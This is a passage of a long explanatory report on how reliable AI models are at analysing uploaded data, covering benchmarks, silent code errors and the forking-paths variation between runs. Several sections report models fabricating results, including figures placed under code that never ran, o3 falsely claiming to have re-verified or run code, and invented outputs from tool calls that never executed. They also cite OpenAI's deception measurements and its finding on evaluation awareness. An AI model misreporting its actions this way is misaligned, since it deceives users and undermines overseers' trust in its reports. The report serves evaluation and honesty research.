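In September 2026, data scientist Nate Rosidi tested two OpenAI models on uploaded files and described the results in KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*. He used GPT-5.6 Terra for a fast first pass and GPT-5.6 Luna for a separate set of unhurried runs. The first file lists 40 orders from January 2024, 18 of them not yet delivered. The second has 59 rows of annual sales for eight regions, and the third has 352 rows about Olympic athletes. Rosidi asked questions a business team might ask, such as which region performs best.

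The test is evidence that certain errors occur, but it doesn't establish how often, because it consists of a handful of runs and Rosidi gives neither their number nor any error rates. Luna did better on one question, but Rosidi changed both the model and the pace, so either could explain the improvement. KDnuggets is a trade site, and Rosidi founded StrataScratch, a business that prepares people for data-science interviews. The files come from interview questions, and at least one contains an obvious dummy record, an athlete called John Testman. According to the headline, the model makes the same mistakes "every time", but Rosidi describes a run without one of them. However, he printed the code behind the correct values, so anyone with the files can check them.

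The table compares what the models wrote with what the files contain.

| File and run | Claimed | Actual | Code behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, first pass | 50 orders | 40 | None calculated or printed the figure |
| Orders, first pass | 28 orders pending | 18 | None calculated or printed the figure |
| Regional sales, first pass | APAC sales of $3.68M | 3675.49, with no unit | The run executed no code |
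| Regional sales, first pass | APAC has 32% of all sales | 30.4% | The run executed no code |
| Regional sales, Luna | APAC "more than 60%" above US West and US East combined | 2.8% above | The run executed code, but the claim was wrong |

The reply about orders said that 22 of 50 had delivery dates and that the other 28 were pending. The 22 was correct, but the 50 and the 28 were wrong. The errors are hard to notice because 22 and 28 do add up to 50. The wrong figures were in a closing caveat, which made the reply look more careful.

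In the first run on regional sales, the model printed a short pandas program and wrote figures underneath it. Rosidi found from the session log that the program had never run. A user who saw only the reply would have seen a plausible program, a precise total and a statement that the data was clear. OpenAI lets developers request the output of executed code along with the answer, which would also show that no code had run.

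The $3.68M was probably not a pure guess, because 3675.49 thousand rounds to 3.68 million and a blind guess would be unlikely to get three digits right. The file has only 59 rows, so its contents may have been in the context, and the model could then have added up the APAC rows itself. The 32% may also be based on the data, since leaving out the file's three duplicate rows for US West would lower the overall total and raise APAC's share above 30.4%. Neither explanation supports the dollar sign or the "million", because the sales column has no unit. The model also placed its figures under a program that never ran, as if they were its output, which is fabrication even if some of the digits came from real data.

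Luna ran its queries on the same file, and in the same passage it correctly put APAC 32% ahead of northern Europe. Its other comparison, the 60% figure, was far off, since APAC's 3675.49 exceeds the 3575.70 of the two US regions by only 2.8%. Rosidi calls the 60% invented, but it could also be an arithmetic error if the regional totals were in the output. Either way, Luna had run code and still gave a wrong figure in the prose it wrote afterwards.

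In the other mistakes Rosidi describes, the model chose the wrong data or handled it badly. It measured delivery time from shipping (2.6 days) when the question was about the time from ordering (6.09 days). It also wrongly concluded that deliveries were getting faster, because the slowest recent orders had not arrived yet. When it compared the heights of medal winners and other athletes, it didn't mention that 226 of the 352 rows had no height.

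### When the model checked its own answers

Rosidi then had the model review each first-pass answer in a new session. He pasted in the full answer, attached the same file, said the figures were going to executives and asked for a check of every number. He describes the results for orders and athletes but not for regional sales, so it is unknown whether a review would have caught the $3.68M figure.

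In the review of the orders, the model ran code and corrected 50 to 40 and 28 to 18. It approved the remaining claims, including the 2.6-day delivery time and the supposed improvement in speed. It did not recognize that the 18 undelivered orders it had just counted were the reason speed only appeared to improve. A reader would have had more reason to trust the revised reply, although two of its main conclusions were still wrong.

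The review of the athletes made one answer worse. It first addressed a real error. The model had calculated the medal rate per row, but the question was about athletes, some of whom appear in several rows. The review changed the rate to 35.4%. The original answer also gave average heights of 176.5 cm for medal winners and 176.2 cm for the others, and concluded that height barely mattered. The review replaced these with 176.4 and 175.5 cm, labelled the old 176.2 a major error and concluded that taller athletes do appear to win more medals. Rosidi found no consistent way of grouping the rows that gives 175.5. On the 126 rows with a recorded height, the difference between the groups is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.87). The review also left out the real problem, which was that 226 heights were missing.

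The model ran no code in this session, although it had the file, a sandbox and an explicit request to verify the numbers. The log therefore shows no calculation for either the 35.4%, which corrected one figure, or the 175.5 cm, which introduced an error in another. Rosidi could tell which was right only by calculating both from the file.

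## When is an analysis that did run still wrong?

A silent error is a mistake in code that runs without an error message and returns a plausible wrong answer. Code works well for an analysis when the question has only one meaning, the file loads as its owner intended and there is one accepted method. Otherwise the model has to choose what the question means, how to read the file or which method to use, and its answer often leaves the choice out.

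### Reading the question

In September 2025, Paul Bradshaw, who teaches data journalism at Birmingham City University, uploaded a 10,000-row file on gender pay gaps at British companies to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. He reports in Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis* that the tools could calculate accurately but did not always calculate what he had meant to ask for.

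One of his questions was which company had the biggest pay gap. If men's mean hourly pay is m and women's is w, the gap is (m − w) / m × 100, so a negative number means women are paid more on average. The biggest gap in the file was −549.7, at Senior Salmon Ltd, where women's mean pay was 549.7% higher than men's. None of the four tools found it, because they looked for the highest number and −549.7 is the lowest. A program that takes the maximum of the column correctly returns 100, the biggest gap in men's favour, while one that removes the minus signs first correctly returns 549.7, the biggest gap in either direction.

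Two companies tied with a gap of 100%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot named only Gower Timber, which came first alphabetically, while Claude named both. A gap of 100% would mean that women earned nothing, so both entries may well be errors in the file. Such rows are often the answer to questions about the biggest or smallest value.

Bradshaw's other questions led to similar problems. ChatGPT took the "typical" pay gap to be the median of the companies' mean gaps, and Gemini took it to be the median of their median gaps. When he asked about football clubs, which no column identifies, Gemini filtered by the industry code for sports clubs and GPT-5 kept companies with "football" in their names. Claude's filter also accepted any name containing "limited", so it excluded hardly any companies. Only the older GPT-4o asked how the file identified clubs. Copilot calculated the typical gap for "all companies"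 from a single industry, because the previous question had been about that industry.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the results are weak evidence of how often current products make these mistakes. But when a question doesn't make clear which meaning of "biggest" the user has in mind, even a better model can only ask or report both answers.

### Loading the file

*AI Generated Code Looked Right, but the Data Was Wrong* (Płoński, 2026) describes a diabetes file that loaded in the right shape but with its values in the wrong columns. Płoński was testing a data-analysis assistant made by his own company, MLJAR. The model wrote an ordinary pandas command to read the file. The command ran without error and produced a table with the expected 768 rows and 9 columns, but the table listed 148 pregnancies for the first patient.

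An extra comma in the file made pandas treat the first value in each row as a row label, which shifted the remaining values one column to the left.

| Column | First three patients, loaded correctly | As the program first loaded them |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 6, 1, 8 | 148, 85, 183 (their glucose values) |
| Age | 50, 31, 32 | 0s and 1s (from the Outcome column) |
| Outcome | 0s and 1s | Empty |

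MLJAR's assistant sends the output back to the model with a prompt to look for problems. The model flagged the high average number of pregnancies and the empty last column, and Płoński spotted the 148 himself. He has a commercial interest in this feature, and a single case doesn't show how often it works. This error was also unusually easy to see, because swapping two columns with similar ranges would not have produced an impossible value.

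A program can still miss rows after a file loads correctly. When Bradshaw asked how many companies had a particular industry code, Copilot's first program missed the codes that had an invisible line break in front of them. To count companies in Birmingham, ChatGPT and Gemini looked for addresses containing "Birmingham", while Claude also included postcodes beginning with B and a digit. All four tools would have included a company on a Birmingham Road in another city.

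An analysis can also lose data when it combines files. If one table lists a customer as "AB-102" and another as "AB102", a join that keeps only matching rows drops that customer without an error. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) describes the Data Agent Benchmark, which includes this problem on purpose. Each task spreads its data across at least two database systems with inconsistent identifiers.

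### Missing values

Suppose delays.csv gains a sixth delivery that has not arrived yet, so its delay is blank. The program from the first section now prints "n = 6" and "mean = 10.0", because pandas counts all six rows but skips blanks when it averages. A program that fills blanks with zero prints 8.3. If the sixth delivery is already 30 days late, the true mean will be at least (50 + 30) / 6 = 13.3 days. Both programs run without errors, and neither prints a warning that the worst delay is missing. The model in Rosidi's test made the same mistake with its undelivered orders.

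Another problem is that programs can treat blanks in a grouping column differently. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models the public appointment records of New Brunswick, Canada. They asked the models to calculate how often each organisation reappoints people, and then to run a regression testing whether that rate depends on the number of appointments. About 56 of the 3,718 records (1.5%) do not name an organisation. Some programs kept these records as a separate group and others dropped them, so the regressions used different data. Pandas drops them by default, so a model can exclude them without writing any code to do so.

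### Choosing the method

Errors in method are harder to find because the output contains nothing impossible. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-examine ten studies from a management journal. One agent wrote the statistical programs and another reviewed them before anyone used the results. The reviewer found five flaws serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 that were major but less serious. Most were ordinary engineering problems, but two were statistical.

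In one, the agent had written what it labelled a randomisation test. Such a test reassigns the treatment in ways that could really have occurred, recalculates the effect each time, and counts how often chance alone produces an effect as large as the one observed. The agent's shuffling procedure was invalid, so the p-value would have been meaningless. In the other, the agent had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, such as in the years before a policy began, but the real effect had contaminated the test's data. Gao and Xiao note that both programs would have produced plausible numbers. The reviewing agent caught both errors before the human review, which is evidence that a separate check of the code can find errors that checking the output would miss.

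### Wording the conclusion

Even after its code has run, a model can describe the result wrongly. *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a data-analysis benchmark from Microsoft researchers, examined the failures of OpenAI's o4-mini. In many cases the plot pointed to a different conclusion from the program's printed output. The model also misread units, for example by treating months as years or decades. One possible reason for the mismatched plots is that a model may never see the chart it has drawn, as in the film example in the first section.

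A model can also overstate a result even when its sentence matches the output. In the New Brunswick task, the regression produces a slope and a t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error. A t-statistic between about −2 and 2 is consistent with no relationship. If a program prints a negative slope with a t-statistic of −0.5, the sentence "larger organisations reappoint fewer people" matches the sign of the slope, but the data do not support it.

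### Benchmark scores

ConDABench measures how often models get through all these stages. Dutta and colleagues started from 338 published analyses, including data journalism, scientific articles and notebooks, and had a language model extract questions and answers. A second model then wrote code for each question without seeing the answer, while a reviewer that knew the answer gave hints. The reviewer had to avoid giving the answer away, because a coder told that history was the largest department, for instance, could hard-code "History" instead of finding the largest department in the data. The researchers dropped every question for which no program reproduced the published answer, which left 1,420 of 2,398.

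During the test, a model may ask about anything unclear, and GPT-4o plays the user. For example, if the question concerns "low-budget" films, GPT-4o can check the reference program and reply that this means under $1 million. A question counts as deep if the coder needed at least three rounds of hints to reproduce the answer, and as shallow otherwise.

| Model and software | All questions | Shallow (1,317) | Deep (103) |
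|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain tool calls | 81.1% | 83.1% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini, plain tool calls | 72.5% | 74.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5-chat, plain tool calls | 70.2% | 72.0% | 46.6% |
| o3, ReAct-style agent | 64.3% | 66.0% | 41.8% |

The best model answered about five in six shallow questions correctly, but only slightly more than half of the deep ones. The software mattered as much as the model, since o3 scored 17 points lower in a different agent. More reasoning did not always help. o4-mini scored 65.0% at low effort, 72.5% at medium and 67.2% at high, where it relied more on its own reasoning and less on the data.

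Small differences in these scores mean little, because GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with human markers 88% of the time. Experts who checked 275 of the questions also found that about 7% needed correction. The newest model in the test dates from August 2025, so current models may do better. The benchmark leaves out any question that the coder could not solve even with hints, which probably makes it easier than real work.

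*DABstep* (2025), from the payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face, has about 450 questions that require a model to combine data with written documents. Easy questions require at least two sources and three steps, and hard ones require at least three sources and six steps. According to the *DABStep Leaderboard* from Adyen and Hugging Face, each question has one correct answer and a model's answer must match it almost exactly, so an otherwise sound analysis with one wrong filter gets no credit. Google Research's *DS-STAR*, an agent that revises its work in rounds, needed an average of 5.6 rounds for hard questions and 3.0 for easy ones.

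NVIDIA took first place on DABstep in March 2026, according to its article *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026). According to daily.dev's summary of the article, a large model first wrote a library of helper functions from representative tasks, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the library to answer the questions. The system was therefore prepared for this kind of question, while a person who uploads an unfamiliar file to a chatbot has no such library. By August 2026, Adyen and Hugging Face had stopped accepting new results for validation and were preparing a second version of the benchmark.

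DSBench, from 2024, covers data analysis and predictive modelling, with long instructions, large files and several tables per task. Some of its questions come from ModelOff, a financial-modelling competition. Researchers have since used DSBench questions to train models, and a high score from a model trained on them would be weaker evidence of its ability.

In *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked whether smaller open models fail because they misunderstand the data, write bad code or plan badly. They tested models on the 411 statistical and causal questions in QRData and on 239 research tasks from DiscoveryBench, and concluded that planning is decisive.

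| Model | QRData accuracy | QRData code error rate | DiscoveryBench accuracy | DiscoveryBench code error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 36.5% | 43.3% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.7% | 34.6% | 14.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 53.5% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.2% | 20.7% | 27.6% | 31.7% |

The evidence that planning is the main obstacle is partly indirect. Zhu and colleagues ruled out data comprehension as the main obstacle because giving the models column names, data types and sample rows barely improved their scores, and adding irrelevant tables barely lowered them. The model specialised for code did no better than the general one of the same size. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini sort 354 wrong responses by type. Most had faults of reasoning, such as a wrong hypothesis or stopping too early, and only a small fraction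 had defective code.

However, the larger Qwen models scored higher and also wrote fewer faulty programs, so coding and planning improved together and their effects can't be separated using the table. Size also seems to matter more than openness. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, scored 65.2% on QRData and 36.8% on DiscoveryBench, ahead of the closed GPT-4o with 59.9% and 28.0%. The sorted errors are the best evidence that planning matters, and they fit the earlier examples, in which the code ran but the model had made a mistake in deciding what it should do.

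### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A benchmark that accepts only one answer per question cannot properly score questions with several correct answers. Statisticians call the many reasonable choices in an analysis a "garden of forking paths". In one experiment, 29 teams of human analysts used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

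In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a June 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argued that people could no longer discuss this problem without considering language models. She described a fear of "lowest common denominator" analyses, in which the model does whatever is most popular. She also saw a possible benefit, since people struggle to keep many assumptions in mind at once and an assistant could track them and interrupt when one mattered. Hullman offered no measurements, but later experiments are relevant to both points.

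Cui and Alexander ran the New Brunswick task 480 times, with ten runs for each combination of six models, two prompt styles and four temperatures. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token, and at zero it should almost never do so. The models couldn't correct their scripts because they never saw the results. When one prompt contained the whole task, 239 of 240 runs produced a regression. When the researchers split the task into five prompts, 169 of the 240 runs did, according to the paper's chart (the text implies 175). Gemini Flash 3 failed all 40 of its split runs because it mishandled a file path.

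The runs that finished did not all agree, even at temperature zero. The slopes differed in size and sign and fell into clusters, which suggests that the programs processed the data in a few distinct ways. Most of the differences arose before the regression. Under the prompt, a record counted as a reappointment if the same name, position and organisation had appeared before. Programs broke ties between records differently, so they differed on which record came first. Most t-statistics were near zero, as in the human analysis, but a few runs gave values that an analyst could report as significant. Cui and Alexander do not claim that every result that differs from the human one is wrong.

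Letting the model see its output and revise does not remove the variation. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a working Python session, a hypothesis and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate. They collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets, one of them the referee data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited each analysis and passed 3,303, or 67%. On a question about television news and political views, estimates from the analyses that passed still ranged from negative to positive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models that produced the analyses, and its own were rejected least often, so it may have favoured its own way of working.

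The user's wording can also shift the results. Bertran and colleagues found that agents encouraged to search for supporting evidence declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The audit reduced this gap but did not close it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), by contrast, agents given personas with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Perhaps a full persona steers a model more strongly than a single remark about plausibility.

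In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents running on Claude measure market trends from ten years of trades in a large American share fund. The choice to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation between agents in the volume results. Agents that used dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be true, because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by the price. If trading falls from 100 shares at $200 to 80 shares at $300, share volume drops by 20% while dollar volume rises from $20,000 to $24,000.

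Written reviews by other agents barely changed the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports led many of them to change their approach, but for no evident reason. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

The pilot also gives some support to Hullman's fear. All 150 agents fitted the same basic type of trend line, and none used a method based on relative changes, which 58% of human teams in an earlier study had chosen. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they asked for an average change per year. Gao and Xiao's main study gives some support to her hope. They had agents list the reasonable choices behind each of the ten published papers and run the combinations, at a median cost of $56 per paper. Depending on the paper, anywhere from none to most of the valid analyses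 supported the published conclusion, with the same sign and statistical significance.

### When the evidence supports trust

The strongest evidence for trusting a result comes from questions with a settled definition. Gao and Xiao repeated the pilot with 35 OpenAI agents running on newer models that share the Codex name with the 2022 model. The median trend in the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, was −6.2% a year with both companies' models. The median trend in volatility was 2.9% a year with OpenAI's models and 3.1% with Anthropic's.

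A documented method also helps. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written specification from the referee study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, even though they were free to depart from the specification. Gao and Xiao's agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers from the original data and code. A user can get closer to these conditions by naming the columns, the rows to include and the formula.

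A result is also trustworthy only if the data match what the program assumes about them. Printing the row count and each column's number of blanks, minimum and maximum would have revealed the 148 pregnancies, the undelivered sixth order and the −549.7. Someone who knows the data still has to read that printout, then check the written answer against the program's output.

When a question leaves the definition or method open, one run is weak evidence. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies. Disagreement between the runs is a useful warning, but runs can also agree because the agents made the same choice of method. Of the 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. As a result, the middle half of the OpenAI estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, against 10.7 for Claude. Someone who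 saw only the OpenAI runs would have had little reason to suspect that measuring volume in dollars reverses the answer.

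## What do models do when the tool or the data is missing?

The tool or the file may be missing because the developer didn't list the code tool, the sandbox returns an error every time, or the user asks about a file that never uploaded. The honest reply is then that the model has no result. These cases are easier to grade than cases where code ran on a real file, because any figure the model attributes to the missing tool or file is made up.

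### o3 without a code tool

In April 2025, around the release of o3, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version that had no code tool. The version OpenAI released could run Python, so the study is better evidence of how o3 behaves when a developer hasn't given it a code tool than of how it behaves in ChatGPT.

Transluce had a second language model, the investigator, play the user and try to get the tested model to claim falsely that it had run code. For each model, Transluce ran 400 conversations in which the investigator had no examples (zero-shot) and 500 in which it had examples to learn from (few-shot), except that o3 had 2,000 few-shot conversations. A conversation counted as a success if the false claim received a severity grade of 4 or 5.

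Transluce found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than OpenAI's GPT models did, but warned against drawing general comparisons from the rates. Each rate measures how often an investigator succeeded in deliberately eliciting a false claim, which depends on whether the investigator's approach happened to suit that model. Ordinary users are not usually trying to elicit false claims.

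Some of the claims could not have been true of any language model. Transluce counted 71 claims by o3 that it had run code on an external laptop. If all 71 came from the 2,400 conversations with o3, the rate is about 3%. The count can't be compared with another model's, because o3 had four times as many few-shot conversations in which to make such a claim.

One exchange concerned a modular power, which is the remainder when a large power is divided by another number. For example, 3⁸ = 6,561, and dividing by 7 leaves 2. Computers avoid the huge intermediate number by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder:

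```
3² = 9          remainder 2
3⁴ = 2² = 4     remainder 4
3⁸ = 4² = 16    remainder 2
```

If the first remainder is wrongly written as 3, the next two become 2 and 4, so the final answer is 4. An exponent of around a billion takes about 30 squarings, and a slip in any of them can change every digit of the result. Rounding gives a rough check on ordinary multiplication, but it doesn't help here because a remainder can be anything from 0 to one less than the divisor.

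o3 gave its answer as 505690622. When the user questioned it, o3 said that it had "re-verified" the number. The user then offered 408138267, and o3 adopted that instead. A calculation like this has only one right answer, so either the supposed check had confirmed a wrong number or o3 had abandoned a right one. o3 had no program to run, so at best it had gone through the steps again in text. A user who took "re-verified" to mean a second run of the code would have trusted the first answer more for no good reason.

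Transluce proposed several causes, which a later section covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later reported similar behaviour, with o3 sometimes making false claims about actions it had taken, saying it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or inventing past experiences.

### Rewarding GPT-5 for admitting failure

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model in GPT-5 (released in August 2025), to admit when it could not do a task. OpenAI treats failure to admit this as deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. This is broader than fabrication as defined here because it includes, for example, a reply that sounds more confident than the reasoning behind it.

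During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. It built these tasks in three settings where earlier reasoning models had done badly:

- **Coding:** the task had an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access, missing hardware or simply too much work.
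- **Broken tools:** the question required a tool such as a web browser, but OpenAI had disabled the tool or made it return error codes. Earlier models had invented information when a tool was unreliable.
- **Missing inputs:** OpenAI deleted something important from the request, such as the image that a question was about. Earlier models had made up an answer or claimed to have solved the task.

OpenAI created the obstacle, so it knew in advance what an honest reply would be. In ordinary training, a grader that checks only the final answer may accept a plausible but made-up one.

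OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on four tests. The first used impossible coding tasks, and the second used browsing tools that did not work. The third used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with the charts removed. The fourth was AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or unanswerable. Its recall score is the share of such questions that the model declines to answer.

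| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Deceptive replies | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | Deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |
| Missing chart images | Deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | Recall (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The missing-chart test is the closest to data analysis, because the model is asked about figures it doesn't have. o3 replied deceptively almost nine times out of ten, and gpt-5-thinking did so about one time in eleven, a reduction of 90%. Deceptive replies fell by 82% with broken browsing tools and by 64% on the coding tasks, where gpt-5-thinking did better on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle.

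The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, where gpt-5-thinking still answered 47% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 56% for o3. The training may have carried over only weakly to questions unlike those OpenAI trained on, since the other three tests closely resemble the training settings. Recall doesn't account for needless refusals, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

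OpenAI also ran an automated monitor for deception over a large, representative set of real ChatGPT conversations, covering both the models' hidden reasoning and their replies. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On OpenAI's own test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If both figures held for real conversations, the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0% (flagged share × 0.81 / 0.84). The test-set figures may not hold, because the share of correct flags depends on how common deception is in the conversations being checked.

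These percentages cover every kind of deception that OpenAI counted, some of it minor. They don't measure how often models deceive people who upload a file and ask for an average.

### When an answer must be a single number

The gains on missing images did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compared GPT-5.2 Thinking with its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
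|---|---|---|
| Missing images, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise on missing images to prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model can't follow this instruction and also say that the image is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction and gave a number.

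The strict format explains only part of the rise. With lenient prompts, which left room to mention the missing image, GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer 54% of the time, compared with about 34% for GPT-5.1. The strict format barely changed GPT-5.1's rate. Models evidently differ in whether they follow the format or report that the image is missing.

In automated analysis, developers often require the model to reply with only a number so that another program can read it. If delays.csv fails to upload, a model that follows this instruction has to invent a number, though the same model might have reported the problem in a normal chat.

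The missing-image figure rose from 9% for gpt-5-thinking to 34% for GPT-5.1, but this may reflect a change in what OpenAI measured rather than in how the models behave. In August, OpenAI described the figure as the share of replies classified as deceptive. In December, it described the test as measuring whether the model attempted an answer at all, which would also count a guess that the model labelled as a guess.

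On coding, OpenAI says some of the increase came from tasks that didn't match the code the model was given. GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, since the model was trying in good faith to do what the user asked and was not claiming success without trying. That defence depends on what the model tells the user. In data analysis, the equivalent would be building a stand-in for a missing file, which is harmless only if the model labels it as made up.

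With broken browsing tools, the rate of deceptive replies fell only slightly after the first improvement, from 11% for gpt-5-thinking to 9.4% and then 9.1%. If OpenAI kept the test the same, about one reply in eleven was still deceptive when every call returned an error. The error messages are in the model's context, so it has the information that the tool failed.

Deception in real traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% over the same period by OpenAI's count, which includes lying about which tools had run or what they had returned. Both trends can be true, because most conversations have the tools and inputs they need. If one conversation in 200 is missing an image, a model that invents an answer in 34% of those cases adds 0.17 percentage points to the overall rate, and one that does so in 54% adds 0.27. A small improvement anywhere else would hide the difference. The targeted tests are therefore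 more informative than the traffic figure for someone whose file has failed to load.

### The 2026 system cards

In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI put more weight on ordinary traffic. It took conversations representative of recent GPT-5.2 use, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. The card charts the deception results by category, but its baseline evaluations don't include separate results for missing images, broken tools or impossible coding tasks. The card therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 still tends to answer questions about missing images, as GPT-5.2 did.

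OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to look for large regressions before a release. It acknowledges that the range of settings in which people use the model is hard to reproduce faithfully. A failing sandbox or a missing upload may be among the harder settings to reproduce, because the failure depends on the software around the model as well as the conversation.

One of the categories, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", comes from OpenAI's earlier research on GPT-5.1. As the category shows, a tool call in the log may have a purpose other than computing something the user needs.

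According to the card, GPT-5.4 also asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. This made its replies more precise when the user had already supplied enough information, but OpenAI lists poorer context-seeking when information may be missing as one of GPT-5.4's main weaknesses. A model that asks fewer questions about a patient won't necessarily invent the contents of a missing spreadsheet, but in both cases it should first identify what is missing.

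Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI asks readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and its findings on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is especially relevant to tests with missing tools, because a browser that fails on every call may look like a test, and a model that recognises a test may admit failure more readily than it would in ordinary use.

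All the rates from GPT-5 onwards are OpenAI's measurements of its own models. Outsiders can build similar tests from CharXiv and AbstentionBench, but they can't check the traffic figures, which depend on private conversations and on reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden.

### Calls that never ran

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), an independent study, tested thirteen older models on questions they answered with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In most of these tasks, the simulator always returned the same output for the same request, so Gurram could recompute what the tool should have returned and compare it with the model's answer.

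Unlike the products described earlier, Gurram's software didn't pause a model after a tool call. A model could write a request for the weather in Mumbai and go straight on to write a final answer that included a temperature. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the session without running the request. Of 469 sessions in which a commercial model received no tool output, 462 ended this way.

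The table shows what happened in the sessions where no tool ran, for the eight models with at least 28 such sessions. Each model had 200 sessions in total.

| Model | Sessions in which no tool ran | Of these, reported an invented result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 24 (86%) |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 | 97 (77%) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 190 | 131 (69%) |
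| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 | 52 (67%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81 | 46 (57%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60 | 16 (27%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 | 29 (24%) |

GPT-4.1-mini usually got its tool to run, but almost always invented a result when it didn't. GPT-4o-mini failed to run a tool in most sessions, but invented a result in only a quarter of those. When no tool ran and models didn't invent a result, they refused, said what they intended to do, left a placeholder or wrote nothing. Across all thirteen models, the overall rate of invention rose and fell mostly with how often no tool ran. GPT-4o ran a tool in all 50 of its sessions and invented nothing.

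Gurram used GPT-4.1-mini to classify these replies and calls the counts provisional until people have checked them. His stricter rule-based count, which misses about a third of the cases that GPT-4.1-mini flagged, still found invented results in up to 42.5% of a model's sessions. These rates reflect both the model and the software it runs in. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of sessions with Gurram's software and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for calls. The models also had less warning than in OpenAI's broken-tool test, where an error message arrived before the reply. In Gurram's sessions, the model wrote its answer before it could receive any sign that the call had failed.

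Common scoring methods missed much of this. One automatic method gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4% on ordinary tasks because the model's replies contained words from the reference answer, such as the name of the city. Gurram's comparison with the tool's true output gave it 5.6%. The model ran no tool in 94% of those sessions.

Human markers also misjudged some sessions. Three people marked 100 sessions against references that described the task without giving the correct values. On the 85 sessions that Gurram could check, their majority verdict differed from his in 18. In eight of these, the model had run no tool but described a plausible result, and the markers accepted it. In four others, the model had correctly declined to book an occupied slot or to cancel an event that did not exist, and the markers counted this as a failure.

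Gurram also ran a small pilot with working tools, including web search and a Python sandbox. Four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks, including coding and data analysis, once with simulated tools and once with real ones. The models gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with 23.8% and 15.0%. The pilot counts every such answer as fabricated, even if the model could have answered correctly without a tool, so it probably overstates how often models invent answers to easy questions.

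### When the tool returns the wrong record

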